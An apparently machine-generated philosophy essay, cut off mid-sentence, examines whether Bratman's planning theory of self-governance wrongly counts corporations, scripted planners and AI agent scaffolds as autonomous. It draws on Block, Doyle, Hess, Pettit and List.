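# Whether functional criteria for planning agency attribute autonomy too cheaply

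## How the planning theory explains self-governance

The planning theory is an account, in the philosophy of action, of how people direct their own conduct over time. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, has worked on it since the early 1980s. It began as a theory of intention. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman 1987) treated intentions as elements of larger, partial plans and examined the role of such plans in practical reasoning. Bratman later extended the theory to self-governance, or autonomy. A person governs herself when her own practical standpoint, the set of attitudes that constitutes where she stands on a practical question, directs her thought and action. Bratman explains this by the roles that plans and policies play in a person's life, without appeal to an inner self or to conscious feeling. Critics object that this attributes autonomy too easily. A corporation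 has plans and policies, and so, in some sense, does a computer program that stores a list of goals and works through it.

### What makes an action the agent's own

Suppose Ruth's bakery partner cheated her out of her share. She wants to hurt him, so she posts a lie about rats in his kitchen. On the standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, she acted intentionally because her desire for a result and her belief about how to get it caused the action in the right way. But an addict who would rather resist the drug also acts on a desire and a belief, even though he is acting against what he cares about. In *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2005), Bratman asks what more it takes for the agent herself to direct the action, so that it is not merely the result of earlier causes.

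An explanation of Ruth's self-governance has to appeal to her attitudes and their effects on one another. If we said instead that an inner Ruth stands back from her desires and decides which of them to let through, we would still have to explain what makes this inner Ruth's choices her own. An army can dictate to a president because the two are separate decision-makers with separate points of view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes, but a single mind contains no such pair. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, therefore wants an explanation without "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings". He calls such an explanation "nonhomuncular", from the Latin for a little man.

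Harry Frankfurt made the best-known attempt to explain self-governance in 1971, and *Autonomy and Hierarchy* (2003), another of Bratman's essays, takes it as a starting point. Frankfurt proposed that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is one that she wants to be moved by. If Ruth is moved by vindictiveness and wishes she weren't, she is not acting of her own free will. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't show which side is Ruth's. David Velleman later concluded that there must be some attitude that an agent cannot disown, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman accepts Watson's criticism, but unlike Velleman he looks for attitudes that a person can revise whenever she sees cause, and that still determine where she stands for as long as she holds them.

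### Plans and their jobs

Planning agency, in Bratman's sense, is the capacity to settle in advance what to do, using partial plans that shape later thought and action. People can think through only so much at once, so they decide early and in outline. In *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman attributes the partiality of plans to these limits.

Suppose Ruth decides in January to open her own bakery in the autumn. Her decision settles whether to look for office work, so she can stop asking herself that and reason from the answer. It leaves most of the details open, so she still has to work out how to get premises, an oven and a loan. The plan also filters her options. Her savings must go towards the deposit on a lease, which rules out an expensive lawsuit against her former partner, even if she would like to bring one.

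Plans can do these jobs because they are subject to norms that don't apply to desires. Ruth can want to live by the sea and also want to stay near her sister in the city, even though she knows she can't do both, but she can't sensibly intend both. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) Bratman lists norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability over time. Without the pressure to find means, Ruth would not need to fill in the blanks in her plan, and without the demand for consistency, her plan would not rule out any options. Bratman first defended the norms by arguing that following them serves much of what people care about. According to Metapsychology's review of his 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he later added a second defence, that the norms reflect conditions of self-governance. If an agent's plans contradict one another, it is unclear where she stands.

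### Policies about what counts

A policy is a plan that settles what to do whenever circumstances of a certain kind arise, such as Ruth's policy of paying suppliers within the week. A self-governing policy is a policy about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. Ruth adopts one some time after the business with the rats, when she decides that she will no longer treat hurting her former partner as a reason to do something.

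Ruth may go on wanting revenge for years after adopting the policy. Her plan for the bakery ruled out the lawsuit because of what it would cost, but the policy matters most when revenge would not interfere with her plans. For example, a flour merchant might ask her whether her old partner is good for credit. She could ruin him with a shrug, and none of her plans would rule that out. If the policy is working, she does not treat the pleasure of ruining him as a reason, and she answers on other grounds.

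Revenge is Bratman's own example. He holds that a policy of this sort rules out two trains of thought. In one, Ruth notes that she desires revenge and reasons from there. In the other, she never thinks about her desire, but takes revenge to be a justification and looks for a way to get it. The reviewer of Bratman's collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a single policy can cover both. A policy of giving no weight to *my desire for revenge* concerns a fact about my psychology, and the second train of thought makes no use of that fact. A policy worded like Ruth's, which concerns revenge itself, would cover both. But a rule about the weight of revenge is no longer obviously an attitude towards one's own motives, and Frankfurt thought that reflection on one's own motives set persons apart from other agents.

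Bratman also uses self-governing policies to explain valuing. A mother may believe that the welfare of two other children has more value than her own child's welfare, and still value her own child's more. For Bratman, to value it more is to have a policy of giving it more weight when she decides what to do, so the weights need not follow from a judgement about what is best. The same reviewer wonders whether such a policy is rational in someone with that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bratman's view among "coherentist" accounts of autonomy, which require harmony between a person's motives and the attitudes that represent her point of view. In their strict form, these accounts set no test for the content or origin of those attitudes. Some rival theories require that the agent be able to recognise and respond to good reasons, some that she be able to revise her motives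 through her own reasoning, and some that events outside her control not determine what she does.

### Why a policy speaks for the agent

Watson's challenge also applies to Bratman. Ruth has a desire for revenge and a policy against giving it weight, so why isn't the policy just another attitude competing with the desire? Bratman replies that self-governing policies have "authority to speak for the agent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two grounds for this authority. Such policies specify which desires the agent is to treat as giving her justifying reasons, and they help to establish and support her identity across time.

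The argument rests mostly on the second ground, which borrows from John Locke. Locke held that a woman of sixty is the same person as a certain girl of ten because of a psychological tie, above all memory, and not because a soul or body has persisted. His modern followers add other ties, including the one between an intention and its later execution. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Bratman (2000) says the core features of human agency include seeing ourselves as persisting over time and as beginning, developing and completing projects. Plans and policies are the attitudes whose function is to hold such projects together. So when they control what Ruth does, the control comes from something that helps make her one person over time. This gives it a better claim to be Ruth's own control than control by her passing desires has.

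Bratman distinguishes continuity from connection to explain why even a lifelong grudge does not hold a life together as intentions and policies do. Beliefs and desires can be continuous, in that the same state can persist for years. A connection requires a state whose role involves referring to the same person at another time. Memory refers back to the person who had the experience. Ruth's January intention to apply for a loan in March refers forward to her own carrying it out, and in March her intention refers back. Her grudge may outlast both bakeries, but it need not refer to Ruth at any other time to play its role. Because policies are general, they make such connections across many occasions. But not every intention has authority, since people can form intentions out of weakness and feel alienated from what they then do. This is one reason Bratman gives the central role to policies about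 weights.

This argument relies on a theory of personal identity that Bratman does little to elaborate, as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. It also moves from "this attitude helps to make her one person" to "this attitude is where she stands", and someone could accept the first claim but not the second. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, prefers to explain the stability of intention by a relation of trust between the agent and herself. The argument is most persuasive as a comparison. If Ruth has a standpoint, and it lies somewhere among her attitudes, her policies are better candidates than her urges. We can assume that a human being has a standpoint, but we cannot assume this of a corporation or a program, and the comparison does not establish it.

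### Self-governance over time

So far Ruth has a standpoint and a reason to call it hers. In his 2017 essay, Bratman asks what else she needs to govern herself over months and years, and answers with a four-part model.

The first condition is that the agent be engaged in planned activity that extends over time. For example, Ruth's plan to open a bakery occupies her from January to autumn. Because plans are hierarchical, she can switch from bread to pastry in May and still keep the larger plan. The plan also determines what period is relevant, which commonly extends past the last step to include when she looks back on what she did.

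To govern herself over time, an agent must also govern herself at the relevant moments along the way. At each moment, her standpoint must guide her choice, her choice must accord with that standpoint, and the standpoint must be coherent enough to amount to a clear position. Ulysses ties himself to the mast so that he can hear the sirens and survive. He manages himself over time successfully, but when the sirens call, the rope keeps him on board, and Bratman denies that this is self-governance.

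Governing oneself at each moment is still not enough for self-governance over time. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and who cannot rank the two on a common scale. He decides to stay, then later reconsiders and decides to fight, though his values have not changed. He governs himself on each occasion because he acts on something he values, but the second decision breaks continuity with the first. Bratman calls this shuffling. It reduces the extent to which the young man governs himself over time, even if some higher-level plan, such as a plan to give loyalty its due, survives the change.

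Bratman first thought that the missing links in self-governance over time were those that settled plans create, because plans have the function of settling questions. He concedes that this is inconclusive, since a critic can say that plans have this function only while the agent still judges that the reasons strongly favour the plan, and Sartre's young man never judged that. So Bratman turns to an analogy with people who act together. In his theory of shared agency, several people share an intention when their individual intentions and beliefs interlock in particular ways, and he finds a counterpart for each of these ways within a single life.

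| Two people opening a bakery together | Ruth in January and Ruth in March |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they open it partly by way of the other's intention. | In January she intends to apply for a loan by way of her March intention; in March she intends to follow through on the January one. |
| Each intends that they respond to one another and that their detailed plans fit together. | In January she intends that her outline fit the details she will add; in March she adds details that fit the outline. |
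| Each correctly believes that their intentions depend on one another to persist. | In January her intention depends on her expecting to keep it; in March she may know that she has it only because she formed it in January. |
| Each believes that they will succeed if the intentions persist. | At both times she believes that she will apply if her intention persists. |
| All of this is out in the open between them. | At both times she is in a position to know all of this about herself. |

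Bratman acknowledges that the analogy is only partial. Two partners affect each other, but Ruth in March cannot affect Ruth in January, so a closer parallel is the building of a cathedral over several generations. He also rejects the idea, which he finds in Edward McClennen, of a bargain between earlier and later selves, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one defaults. He does not suppose that Ruth is literally several agents. The analogy supports a metaphor of a person thinking and acting "together" with herself at other times, and Bratman thinks this helps to explain why self-governance over time matters to us.

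He argues that ordinary planning over time already supplies these links when things go as the planner expected. He allows that the intentions involved may be implicit, and that less demanding states might sometimes supply the links instead. This part of the model therefore requires little more of anything that already plans in the full sense.

Last, the standpoint must include, as an end, the agent's governing herself over time. Ruth has to care about this for its own sake, though she may never put it into words. The end is reflexive, meaning that its content refers to that very end, and it is meant to help her keep to a course of action when temptation changes her view of what is worth doing.

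### Sufficient conditions, function and consciousness

Bratman says he aims to describe a kind of psychological functioning that *ensures*, and so is sufficient for, a planning agent's self-governance over time. He calls the result a model of a "robust form" of self-governance and does not claim that all self-governance requires it. His account of shared agency, from which he takes the links between an agent's functioning at different times, also explicitly offers sufficient conditions and leaves room for weaker forms. The reviewer of *Structures of Agency* likewise found him open to other psychological structures playing similar roles.

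If Bratman's conditions for self-governance are meant to be sufficient, one clear case of a planning agent that meets them all and does not govern itself is enough to refute the model. A corporation that lacked the end of governing itself over time would fall outside his robust form of self-governance, but it might still govern itself in some weaker way. Showing that corporations or programs are not autonomous therefore requires a condition that every autonomous agent must meet, and a list of sufficient conditions does not provide one.

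The conditions are also functional, or very nearly so. A functional condition mentions only a state's causes, its effects and its links to other states. It is a functional fact about Ruth's plan that it leads her to look for premises and keeps her from spending the deposit. Whether the plan feels like anything to her is a separate matter. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone has a toothache or when Ruth sees her old partner across the street.

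Bratman's four parts do not mention this inner side. Even the requirement that everything be out in the open for the agent concerns what he calls cognitive accessibility. Ruth must be in a position to know what she intends, whether or not that knowledge has any particular feel. The word in his essay that most suggests feeling is "regret", his term for an agent's later attitude to a decision, but he characterises that attitude by what prompts it and what it is about. Still, his examples are all human beings, who are already conscious. Leaving consciousness out of the explanation does not commit him to the view that autonomy could exist without it.

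### Agency, autonomy and moral standing

People often conflate whether a corporation or a machine is an agent, whether it is autonomous, and whether it has moral standing.

An agent is anything with the capacity to act, and on some views this requires very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a notion of "minimal agency" that includes bacteria, which regulate their interactions with their environment to sustain themselves. Intentional action requires more than this, and autonomy requires more still. If Ruth posts a second lie after adopting her policy, she is an agent and acts intentionally, but she does not govern herself. Alfred Mele uses this distinction to object to Velleman. He argues that someone moved by a desire she rejects still participates in her action, though defectively, and that a theory of intentional action need not also be a theory of autonomy.

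Moral standing is a matter of what others owe to a being for its own sake. Adult humans typically have it together with autonomy and responsibility, which may be why questions about the three get confused. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, uses the term "full-blooded agency" for the human combination of long-range planning, knowledge of one's own reasons and responsibility, among other things. He holds that questions of autonomy arise only for agents of this kind, and that only they can be full bearers of duties and rights. Yet a being can have some of these features without the others. As he notes, it would be a mistake to demand that a dog justify chasing you, but most people still think that cruelty to the dog wrongs it. Autonomy doesn't automatically make someone open to blame either, since a person might govern herself without being able to tell right from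 wrong. So even if a corporation governed itself, it would take a further argument to show that its shareholders wrong it when they vote to dissolve it.

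## The objection that the conditions are met too easily

Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for self-governance, and nearly all of them concern the work that attitudes do. It would seem to follow that anything with plans and policies that do this work governs itself, whether it consists of neurons, office staff or computer code. A critic can turn this into an argument against the theory:

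1. The theory's conditions for self-governance are purely functional.
2. According to the theory, whatever meets the conditions governs itself.
3. Some corporations and computer programs meet the conditions.
4. Those corporations and programs do not govern themselves.
5. So the conditions do not suffice for self-governance, and the theory is mistaken.

Premise 1 matters because it makes counterexamples easy to find, or to set up.

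Hadisi (2024) groups Bratman with philosophers for whom an action is autonomous "only when and because" it comes from some privileged activity, such as following one's plans and policies. The "only when" goes further than Bratman does, since he claims to describe just one robust form of self-governance, but the "because" exposes him to the objection. If Ruth's conduct is self-governed because it follows from her policies, then the conduct of anything else that follows its policies should be self-governed too, unless some further fact about Ruth helps make her conduct self-governed.

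Someone who thinks that well-organised corporations and AI systems govern themselves rejects premise 4 and keeps the theory as it stands. Someone who thinks that such systems have intentions but no standpoint rejects premise 3. Those who hold that only a conscious subject can be autonomous can either accept the conclusion and add consciousness to the conditions, or say that Bratman was describing conscious people, in which case premise 1 misdescribes his theory. One can also resist premise 3 by pointing to parts of the theory that the critic has overlooked, such as coherence. But anyone who adds a new requirement, for example about who wrote the policies, concedes that the original conditions are insufficient.

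### Block's charge of liberalism

Ned Block raised an earlier version of this objection against functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state such as pain is whatever state has certain causes and effects. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he accused functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them. He called the opposite fault, withholding mental properties from things that have them, "chauvinism".

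Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and a bank of lights shows the signals arriving from the sense organs. Each man has one instruction, such as to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Together the men carry out a complete table of your inputs, outputs and inner states, so a functionalist of the kind Block has in mind must say that the body feels pain when you would. In a larger version, the people of China do the same job for an hour by two-way radio. Block doubts there would be anything it is like to be such a system.

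It seems possible to describe everything that pain does and still leave out how it feels. It is much less clear what we would leave out of Ruth's self-governance if we described everything her policies do, because self-governance is a matter of directing thought and action, and directing is itself a kind of functioning. A critic of the planning theory who thinks a corporation lacks something needed for self-governance therefore has to say what is missing. It might be feeling, an owner for the standpoint, or an ability to recognise good reasons.

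Block could also rely on our knowledge that we have experiences, which has no close parallel for autonomy. Some reply to him that grey matter is no more plausible a basis for experience than a crowd of little men. He answers that we have both brains and experiences, so we know that brains can support them. Ruth knows that she has a toothache in a way that she does not know that she governs herself. She may believe that her policy shaped her answer to the flour merchant when fear of a lawsuit actually held her back.

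Critics of the planning theory can find realistic examples more easily than Block could. His little men must reproduce the organisation of a whole human mind, while plans and policies are a small part of one, and companies and programmers have already built things that resemble that part. But because plans and policies are only part of a mind, the functionalist can reply that if they are not enough, we should add more function. Block's case was designed to rule out that reply.

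If Block is right, a defender cannot rule corporations out simply because they consist of people. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that separately have the organisation pain requires, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer. In reply, Block imagines tiny people who fly spaceships in imitation of electrons and protons. You settle in their part of the universe, eat what grows there, and after some years your body consists mostly of their counterfeit matter. Block thinks you would go on thinking and feeling as before, even though many of your parts would now contain minds. He suggests that the relevant question is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. In a corporation, nearly everything the whole does is done by the minds of its members.

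### Doyle's constitution for a program

*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, by the computer scientist Jon Doyle, appeared in 1987, the same year as Bratman's first book on intention. It sets out a design for a program that would regulate its own reasoning by policies. The program's state is a set of beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of the intentions are standing ones, which remain in force until the agent abandons them. Doyle calls standing intentions about the agent's own attitudes "laws of thought".

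A state is legal if it obeys every such law that it contains. In simplified notation, let S be a set of attitudes, and for any law p let M(p) be the collection of all sets of attitudes that obey p. Then S is legal when S belongs to M(p) for every law p in S. Suppose that one law is to intend to carry an umbrella whenever one believes that it is raining. A state that contains this law and the belief, but not the intention, is illegal. If a program with this law comes to believe that it is raining, it must therefore make some further change, and the simplest is to form the intention. A state without the law can contain the belief but not the intention and still be legal.

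Doyle calls this "constitutional self-government". The agent begins with some laws, can adopt others, and may amend the original ones. It can also reason about what should count in a decision. When its preferences conflict, it can use preferences about preferences to set some aside, which is close to what Ruth does with her wish for revenge.

Doyle thinks consciousness is unnecessary for almost every particular activity of human life. But by consciousness he means self-examination, which is something an agent does, and he leaves open whether his program would feel anything. He also says that an agent that examines itself this way must eventually ask whose values should guide how it changes. His paper is more useful for showing how a critic could attack premise 3. Doyle stipulates that words such as "belief" and "intention" stand for whatever plays certain roles in his design. A program built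 to that design would have policies in his sense by definition, but we could still ask whether they were policies in the sense that applies to Ruth.

### Three doubtful cases

A corporation, a scripted planner and an agent scaffold make good test cases if their details stay fixed. A scripted planner is a program that searches for steps towards a given goal and follows decision rules its programmers wrote. An agent scaffold is ordinary software that calls a language model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its plans and notes.

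| | Corporation | Scripted planner | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Runs ferries | Sends out delivery vans | Handles a small firm's office work |
| Plan | Replace the fleet and open two routes within five years | Deliver the day's parcels by six, using ready-made sequences from a plan library | Move the firm's accounts to new software by the end of June |
| Rule about weights | No saving counts in favour of sailing with a known defect; otherwise each expected serious injury counts as a cost of £5 million | Each late parcel costs five points, each breakage eight, each litre of fuel one | Accuracy counts twice as much as speed; sounding impressive counts for nothing |
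| What applies the rule | Managers | A scoring procedure | The language model, which receives the rule as text |
| Who can change the rule | The board, by six votes out of nine | The programmers | The user, or the agent, which must then tell the user |

The scaffold is modeled on OpenClaw, open-source software in use in 2026 that connects messaging services to an AI coding agent. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, such an agent has its own files and memory and keeps running between conversations. One of the files, SOUL.md, contains standing instructions about tone, opinions and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. Users can also order changes, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* provides a prompt they can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file with stronger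 opinions and remove anything that sounds like an employee handbook.

However, the guide reserves SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, and puts operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. A course from Panaversity lists priorities among the contents of AGENTS.md, so a rule about speed and accuracy would more naturally go there. The test case puts everything into one file that the agent reads and may edit.

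It also adds a plan file. The nearest thing in OpenClaw may be HEARTBEAT.md, a maintenance checklist that one user's agent runs about every thirty minutes, according to the blog Seeking Gradient. But a list of recurring chores is hardly a partial plan. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes a better precedent, a group of agents living in a simulated town called Smallville. A language model uses each agent's stored memories to draft that agent's plan for the day, and can revise the plan as events occur. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such systems "full-fledged planning agents".

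### How far plans and policies take them

If we test the three cases only for plans and policies about weights, we leave out Bratman's requirement that the standpoint be coherent and guide the choice. For self-governance at a single moment, he doubts that the standpoint must also include a concern with self-governance as such. He introduces that concern only to explain self-governance over time.

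The ferry company meets the condition on plans. Since the board settled on two new routes, the managers have stopped debating whether to leave the trade and started looking for berths and crews. They no longer consider buying a cheap old ship that can't enter the new harbours. The company's rule about weights is also effective. When an engineer reports a faulty fire door, the finance director calculates what the company would save by putting off the repair for a week, but the rule excludes that saving as a reason to sail.

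But the plan and the rule have these effects through people who have read them, and a defender can ask whose attitudes they are. Two people who open a bakery together can share an intention without any third agent to hold it. Perhaps the directors and managers share the standpoint in the same way. The critic will answer that the plan can outlast every director who voted for it, and might add that it could be a compromise none of them would have chosen alone.

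Lampert (2021) is more severe about such groups, arguing against Applbaum that a formal group agent must be a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them move it. The account of free moral agency that Applbaum had applied to groups requires both competent self-governance and freedom from other people's control. The ferry company looks like a counterexample to Lampert, because its rule determines which considerations may move it. Whether it is one depends on whether adopting a rule can be the company's way of caring about what moves it, or is only something the directors do.

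The scripted planner also counts as a planner of a sort. Doyle describes programs of the 1970s, such as NOAH, which checked whether a plan's steps would achieve its aim, added steps if they would not, and reordered steps that interfered with one another. The van program does much the same. It has an outline before dawn, and by eight it has filled in the routes and discarded any that would put one van in two places at once. But the label "plan" proves little by itself. Doyle remarks that people often describe data structures as beliefs and procedures as plans. Block describes a Coke machine whose two states one could name "dime-desire" and "nickel-desire", though he says no functionalist would claim that the machine desires anything.

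The planner's table of weights is a poorer match for a self-governing policy. Ruth still wants revenge, but her policy keeps that wish from counting as a reason. The van program has no wishes for its table to restrain, because the table supplies all its motivation. A defender can therefore say that the program has preferences but no policy about which of them to count.

A programmer could easily give it one. Suppose she adds a routine that proposes shortcuts across private land and gives each one a bonus for speed, and then adds a second table that sets the bonus to zero. One part of the program now raises the shortcut's score and another cancels the increase. It is hard to believe that such a small change has made the program autonomous. If the defender agrees, she must explain what Ruth's policy does that the second table doesn't.

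The agent scaffold needs no such addition. It works through its plan over several weeks and revises the plan when the new accounting software rejects a file. Its rule against sounding impressive also targets an existing tendency. The OpenClaw template includes an instruction to skip phrases such as "Great question!", which would be pointless unless language models tended to produce them.

Still, a sentence in a file is a policy only if it functions as one. The Panaversity course proposes asking of each line whether the agent would behave differently without it. This is close to the question a functionalist would ask, since a line that makes no difference plays no functional role. Even a line that does make a difference may not be a policy about how much weight to give different considerations. An instruction to be brief, for example, can shorten every reply without changing what the agent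 treats as a reason. The template's statement that the agent is "becoming someone" is also no evidence that it is, because OpenClaw's developers put the statement there. Block similarly says that when the body full of little men winces, the best explanation is that someone designed it to imitate us.

A defender can also ask whether the agent is supposed to be the language model, the program that calls it, or the whole system, including its files. The model starts each session with no memory of the last except what the files contain. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a similar system called Hermes applies edits made to SOUL.md during a session only when a new session starts. An agent that rewrote its rules at noon might therefore still have the old ones in its standing instructions that evening. The critic should use the whole system as her example, because only that has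 a plan lasting until June.

### What "too cheaply" could mean

The most direct objection is that the theory conflicts with our judgements about cases. It implies that the van program governs itself, which most people would deny. How much this counts against the theory depends on how far we trust the judgement. Block himself calls intuitions of this sort fallible, and notes that it once seemed obvious that the earth stood still. He would reject a doctrine for an absurd consequence only if there were no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. There is some reason to believe the planning theory, because it explains a good deal about people. Our judgements are also less firm about the ferry company than about the vans. We readily say that a company decided to withdraw from a market, though we may mean only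 that its directors did.

A different complaint is that the concept stops being useful. The theory was meant to distinguish Ruth from the addict who acts against what he cares about, and it would still do that if the van program counted as autonomous. But we also want to know why autonomy matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects its value with being accountable for what we do and being free of inner conflict. The van program can't have inner conflict in any sense that should trouble us. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* makes a related argument against accounts that do not require an autonomous agent to be able to respond to reasons. It argues that such accounts leave unexplained why autonomy has value and why anyone ought to promote it, and that they have trouble explaining how autonomous agents could be robustly responsible for their choices. This complaint is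 more fundamental than the appeal to judgement because it would still apply if we got used to calling the van program autonomous.

People may also worry about the practical consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes political autonomy as having one's decisions respected and heeded. If the ferry company governed itself, its lawyers might complain that a safety inspector was violating its autonomy, and the owner of an agent scaffold might blame the scaffold for a mistake the owner should have caught. Both arguments would be bad, because autonomy is separate from moral standing and relieves no one else of responsibility. The worry is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that premise 4 is true.

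Strict criteria also harm people. According to the same encyclopedia, people have deemed children, those with certain cognitive disabilities and members of oppressed groups non-autonomous because they could not meet some criterion. This is the counterpart for autonomy of what Block calls chauvinism.

### People who have no such policies

De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, makes the opposite objection to Bratman, that there can be autonomous agency without self-governing policies. A man might look after his brother for twenty years without ever deciding how much weight to give his brother's needs or having a general view on the matter. He sees that his brother is cold and gets up to close the window. If he governs himself, he does so without the attitudes that are central to Bratman's account.

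This is compatible with such policies being sufficient, but it counts against answering the critic by requiring them. De Mello Ribeiro also finds a tension between the theory's claim that autonomy involves agency extended over time and its claim that demands for consistency, coherence and stability are essential to it. The brother's twenty years of care extend over time as much as any plan does, and it is not obvious that those demands are what unify them.

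*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* presents a similar difficulty as a dilemma for theories that base autonomy on rational self-reflection. Undemanding versions face fatal counterexamples, and demanding ones exclude people we consider autonomous. The paper proposes instead that autonomy consists in acting from one's substantive commitments. That would include the man who closes the window. It might also readmit the ferry company, unless we can say why a safety commitment that its board has written down and its managers act on is not the company's own.

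## The view that some corporations and AI systems do govern themselves

The philosopher Kendy Hess thinks that a safety commitment can be a company's own, whatever its directors privately feel about safety. If she is right, a defender of the planning theory can grant that the ferry company meets the theory's conditions and conclude that it governs itself. The defender then rejects premise 4 of the critic's argument and treats this conclusion as a discovery about companies rather than an absurd consequence of the theory.

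Bratman's refusal to put a little person in Ruth's head supports this. A critic who searches the ferry company for someone who holds its standpoint, and finds only directors, engineers and clerks, is demanding something of the company that nobody demands of Ruth. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Daniel Dennett's description of a human being as an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If Ruth can direct her life although none of her cells directs it, then the lack of a director among a program's parts doesn't show that the program lacks direction.

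### A point of view that belongs to no one person

*The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess, 2014) describes a company as a group of people who coordinate their actions by a "rational point of view", which need not be any member's own. This point of view consists of the company's commitments, meaning its beliefs and desires.

By Hess's standard, members can act on a corporate commitment without intending to follow it or knowing that they are. Suppose an engineer at the ferry company once used its £5 million figure for a serious injury to work out how often to replace the seals on fire doors. A purchasing clerk now orders new seals every March because the stock system prompts her to. She has never heard of the £5 million and thinks the seals are a waste of money. She still acts on the company's commitment by this standard, because she would not have ordered the seals without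 it.

A company can acquire commitments through a board vote, through departments that each settle one part of a question nobody considers as a whole, or through its culture. Hess thinks modern business could not do without the second, since the people who need to contribute to a decision rarely have time to meet. In their book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group's attitudes depend on its members' preferences, but Hess thinks they depend on what the members do, whatever they prefer.

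A company can therefore fail to know what one of its members knows. If an engineer notices oil leaking into the harbour and does nothing about it, the company hasn't discovered the leak. A company can also know something that none of its members knows. Complaints accumulate in the files, one department after another changes its routine, and the leak stops, although nobody has put the whole matter together.

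Hess holds that a group of people *constitutes* a company when its members are able and disposed to coordinate by such a point of view. The company and the group are then in the same place at the same time, but they are distinct, because the same people could exist without forming a company. Membership depends on whose actions regularly shape the point of view and are shaped by it, not on who has a contract.

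This gives the defender a better answer to the question of whose attitudes the plan and the rule are. She had suggested that the directors and managers share them, as two bakers might share an intention, but the rule also operates through the clerk, who shares no such attitude. Hess's standard for acting on a commitment is easy to meet, however. Traders in a fish market would not act as they do without the going price, and their actions shape that price, but a fish market has no point of view. The defender has to rely on the word "rational" to exclude the market, since a company's commitments must fit together and correct one another, which market prices need not do. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, write of companies' "own equivalents" of beliefs, desires and intentions. A critic can also ask, as she could about Doyle's program, whether the equivalent of a policy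 is a policy.

### What a crowd lacks

In a 2023 article in *Inquiry*, Pettit distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. They are easiest to see if we compare the ferry company with the passengers waiting on its quay.

The company aims to open two new routes, and if one harbour refuses it a berth, it will try another. Each passenger wants to reach the island, but the crowd as a whole has no goal. The company's crews follow its timetable even if they think it foolish. They treat the board's announcements as the company's word, whereas nobody on the quay can speak for the passengers in that way. The board also has to construct the company's position, because its nine directors have different opinions and simply counting votes may not yield a consistent result. Finally,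 the company can promise a harbour master that it will dredge the channel, and he can hold it to that, but if the passengers promise him something, he has only their separate promises.

The elements fit well with the planning theory, since a company that can commit itself can settle a matter in advance and let others rely on the decision. But the elements distinguish group agents from collections of people, and self-governance requires more. Suppose a second ferry company has the same safety rule and drops it whenever money is short, to the dismay of its own board. It passes all of Pettit's tests, but it is no more self-governed than the addict. The tests also don't transfer neatly to programs, because a scripted planner has no members who could acquiesce.

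### List's three conditions for free will

List, a philosopher in Munich, has the most general argument on this side, because he applies one set of conditions to people, companies and machines. It concerns free will, which he defines by three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** The agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** The agent sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
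- **Causal control.** The agent's own intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List decides whether something is an intentional agent by looking at how we explain its behaviour. In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), he argues that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents, and that if a science cannot do without a property, we have provisional grounds to think it is real. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. Both steps of the argument can be disputed. List mentions Lars Moen's objection that we cannot properly explain strategic behaviour by a group's members without looking at the individuals. He accepts that some explanations must be at the individual level but denies that all of them can be.

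Anything that runs on deterministic machinery seems to have no alternative possibilities open to it. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a machine has four exact states, *a1*, *a2*, *b* and *c*. State *a1* always leads to *b*, and *a2* always leads to *c*, so the machine is deterministic. If we describe it more coarsely, so that *a1* and *a2* count as a single state, *A*, then the machine can go from *A* to either *b* or *c*. Similarly, the full physical state of a computer may fix what an AI agent does next, while a description of its goals and beliefs leaves two options open.

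Branching of this sort is very common. A roulette wheel has thirty-seven possible outcomes under a coarse description, but it doesn't choose among them. List would reply that only an agent's options count, and he argues that explaining something as an agent already assumes that it has options. Asking why the company bought that berth rather than leasing it makes sense only if the company could have done either. So anything that passes his test for agency also has alternative possibilities, and the second condition excludes nothing further.

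Causal control is a more exact requirement. An intention is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactual statements are true:

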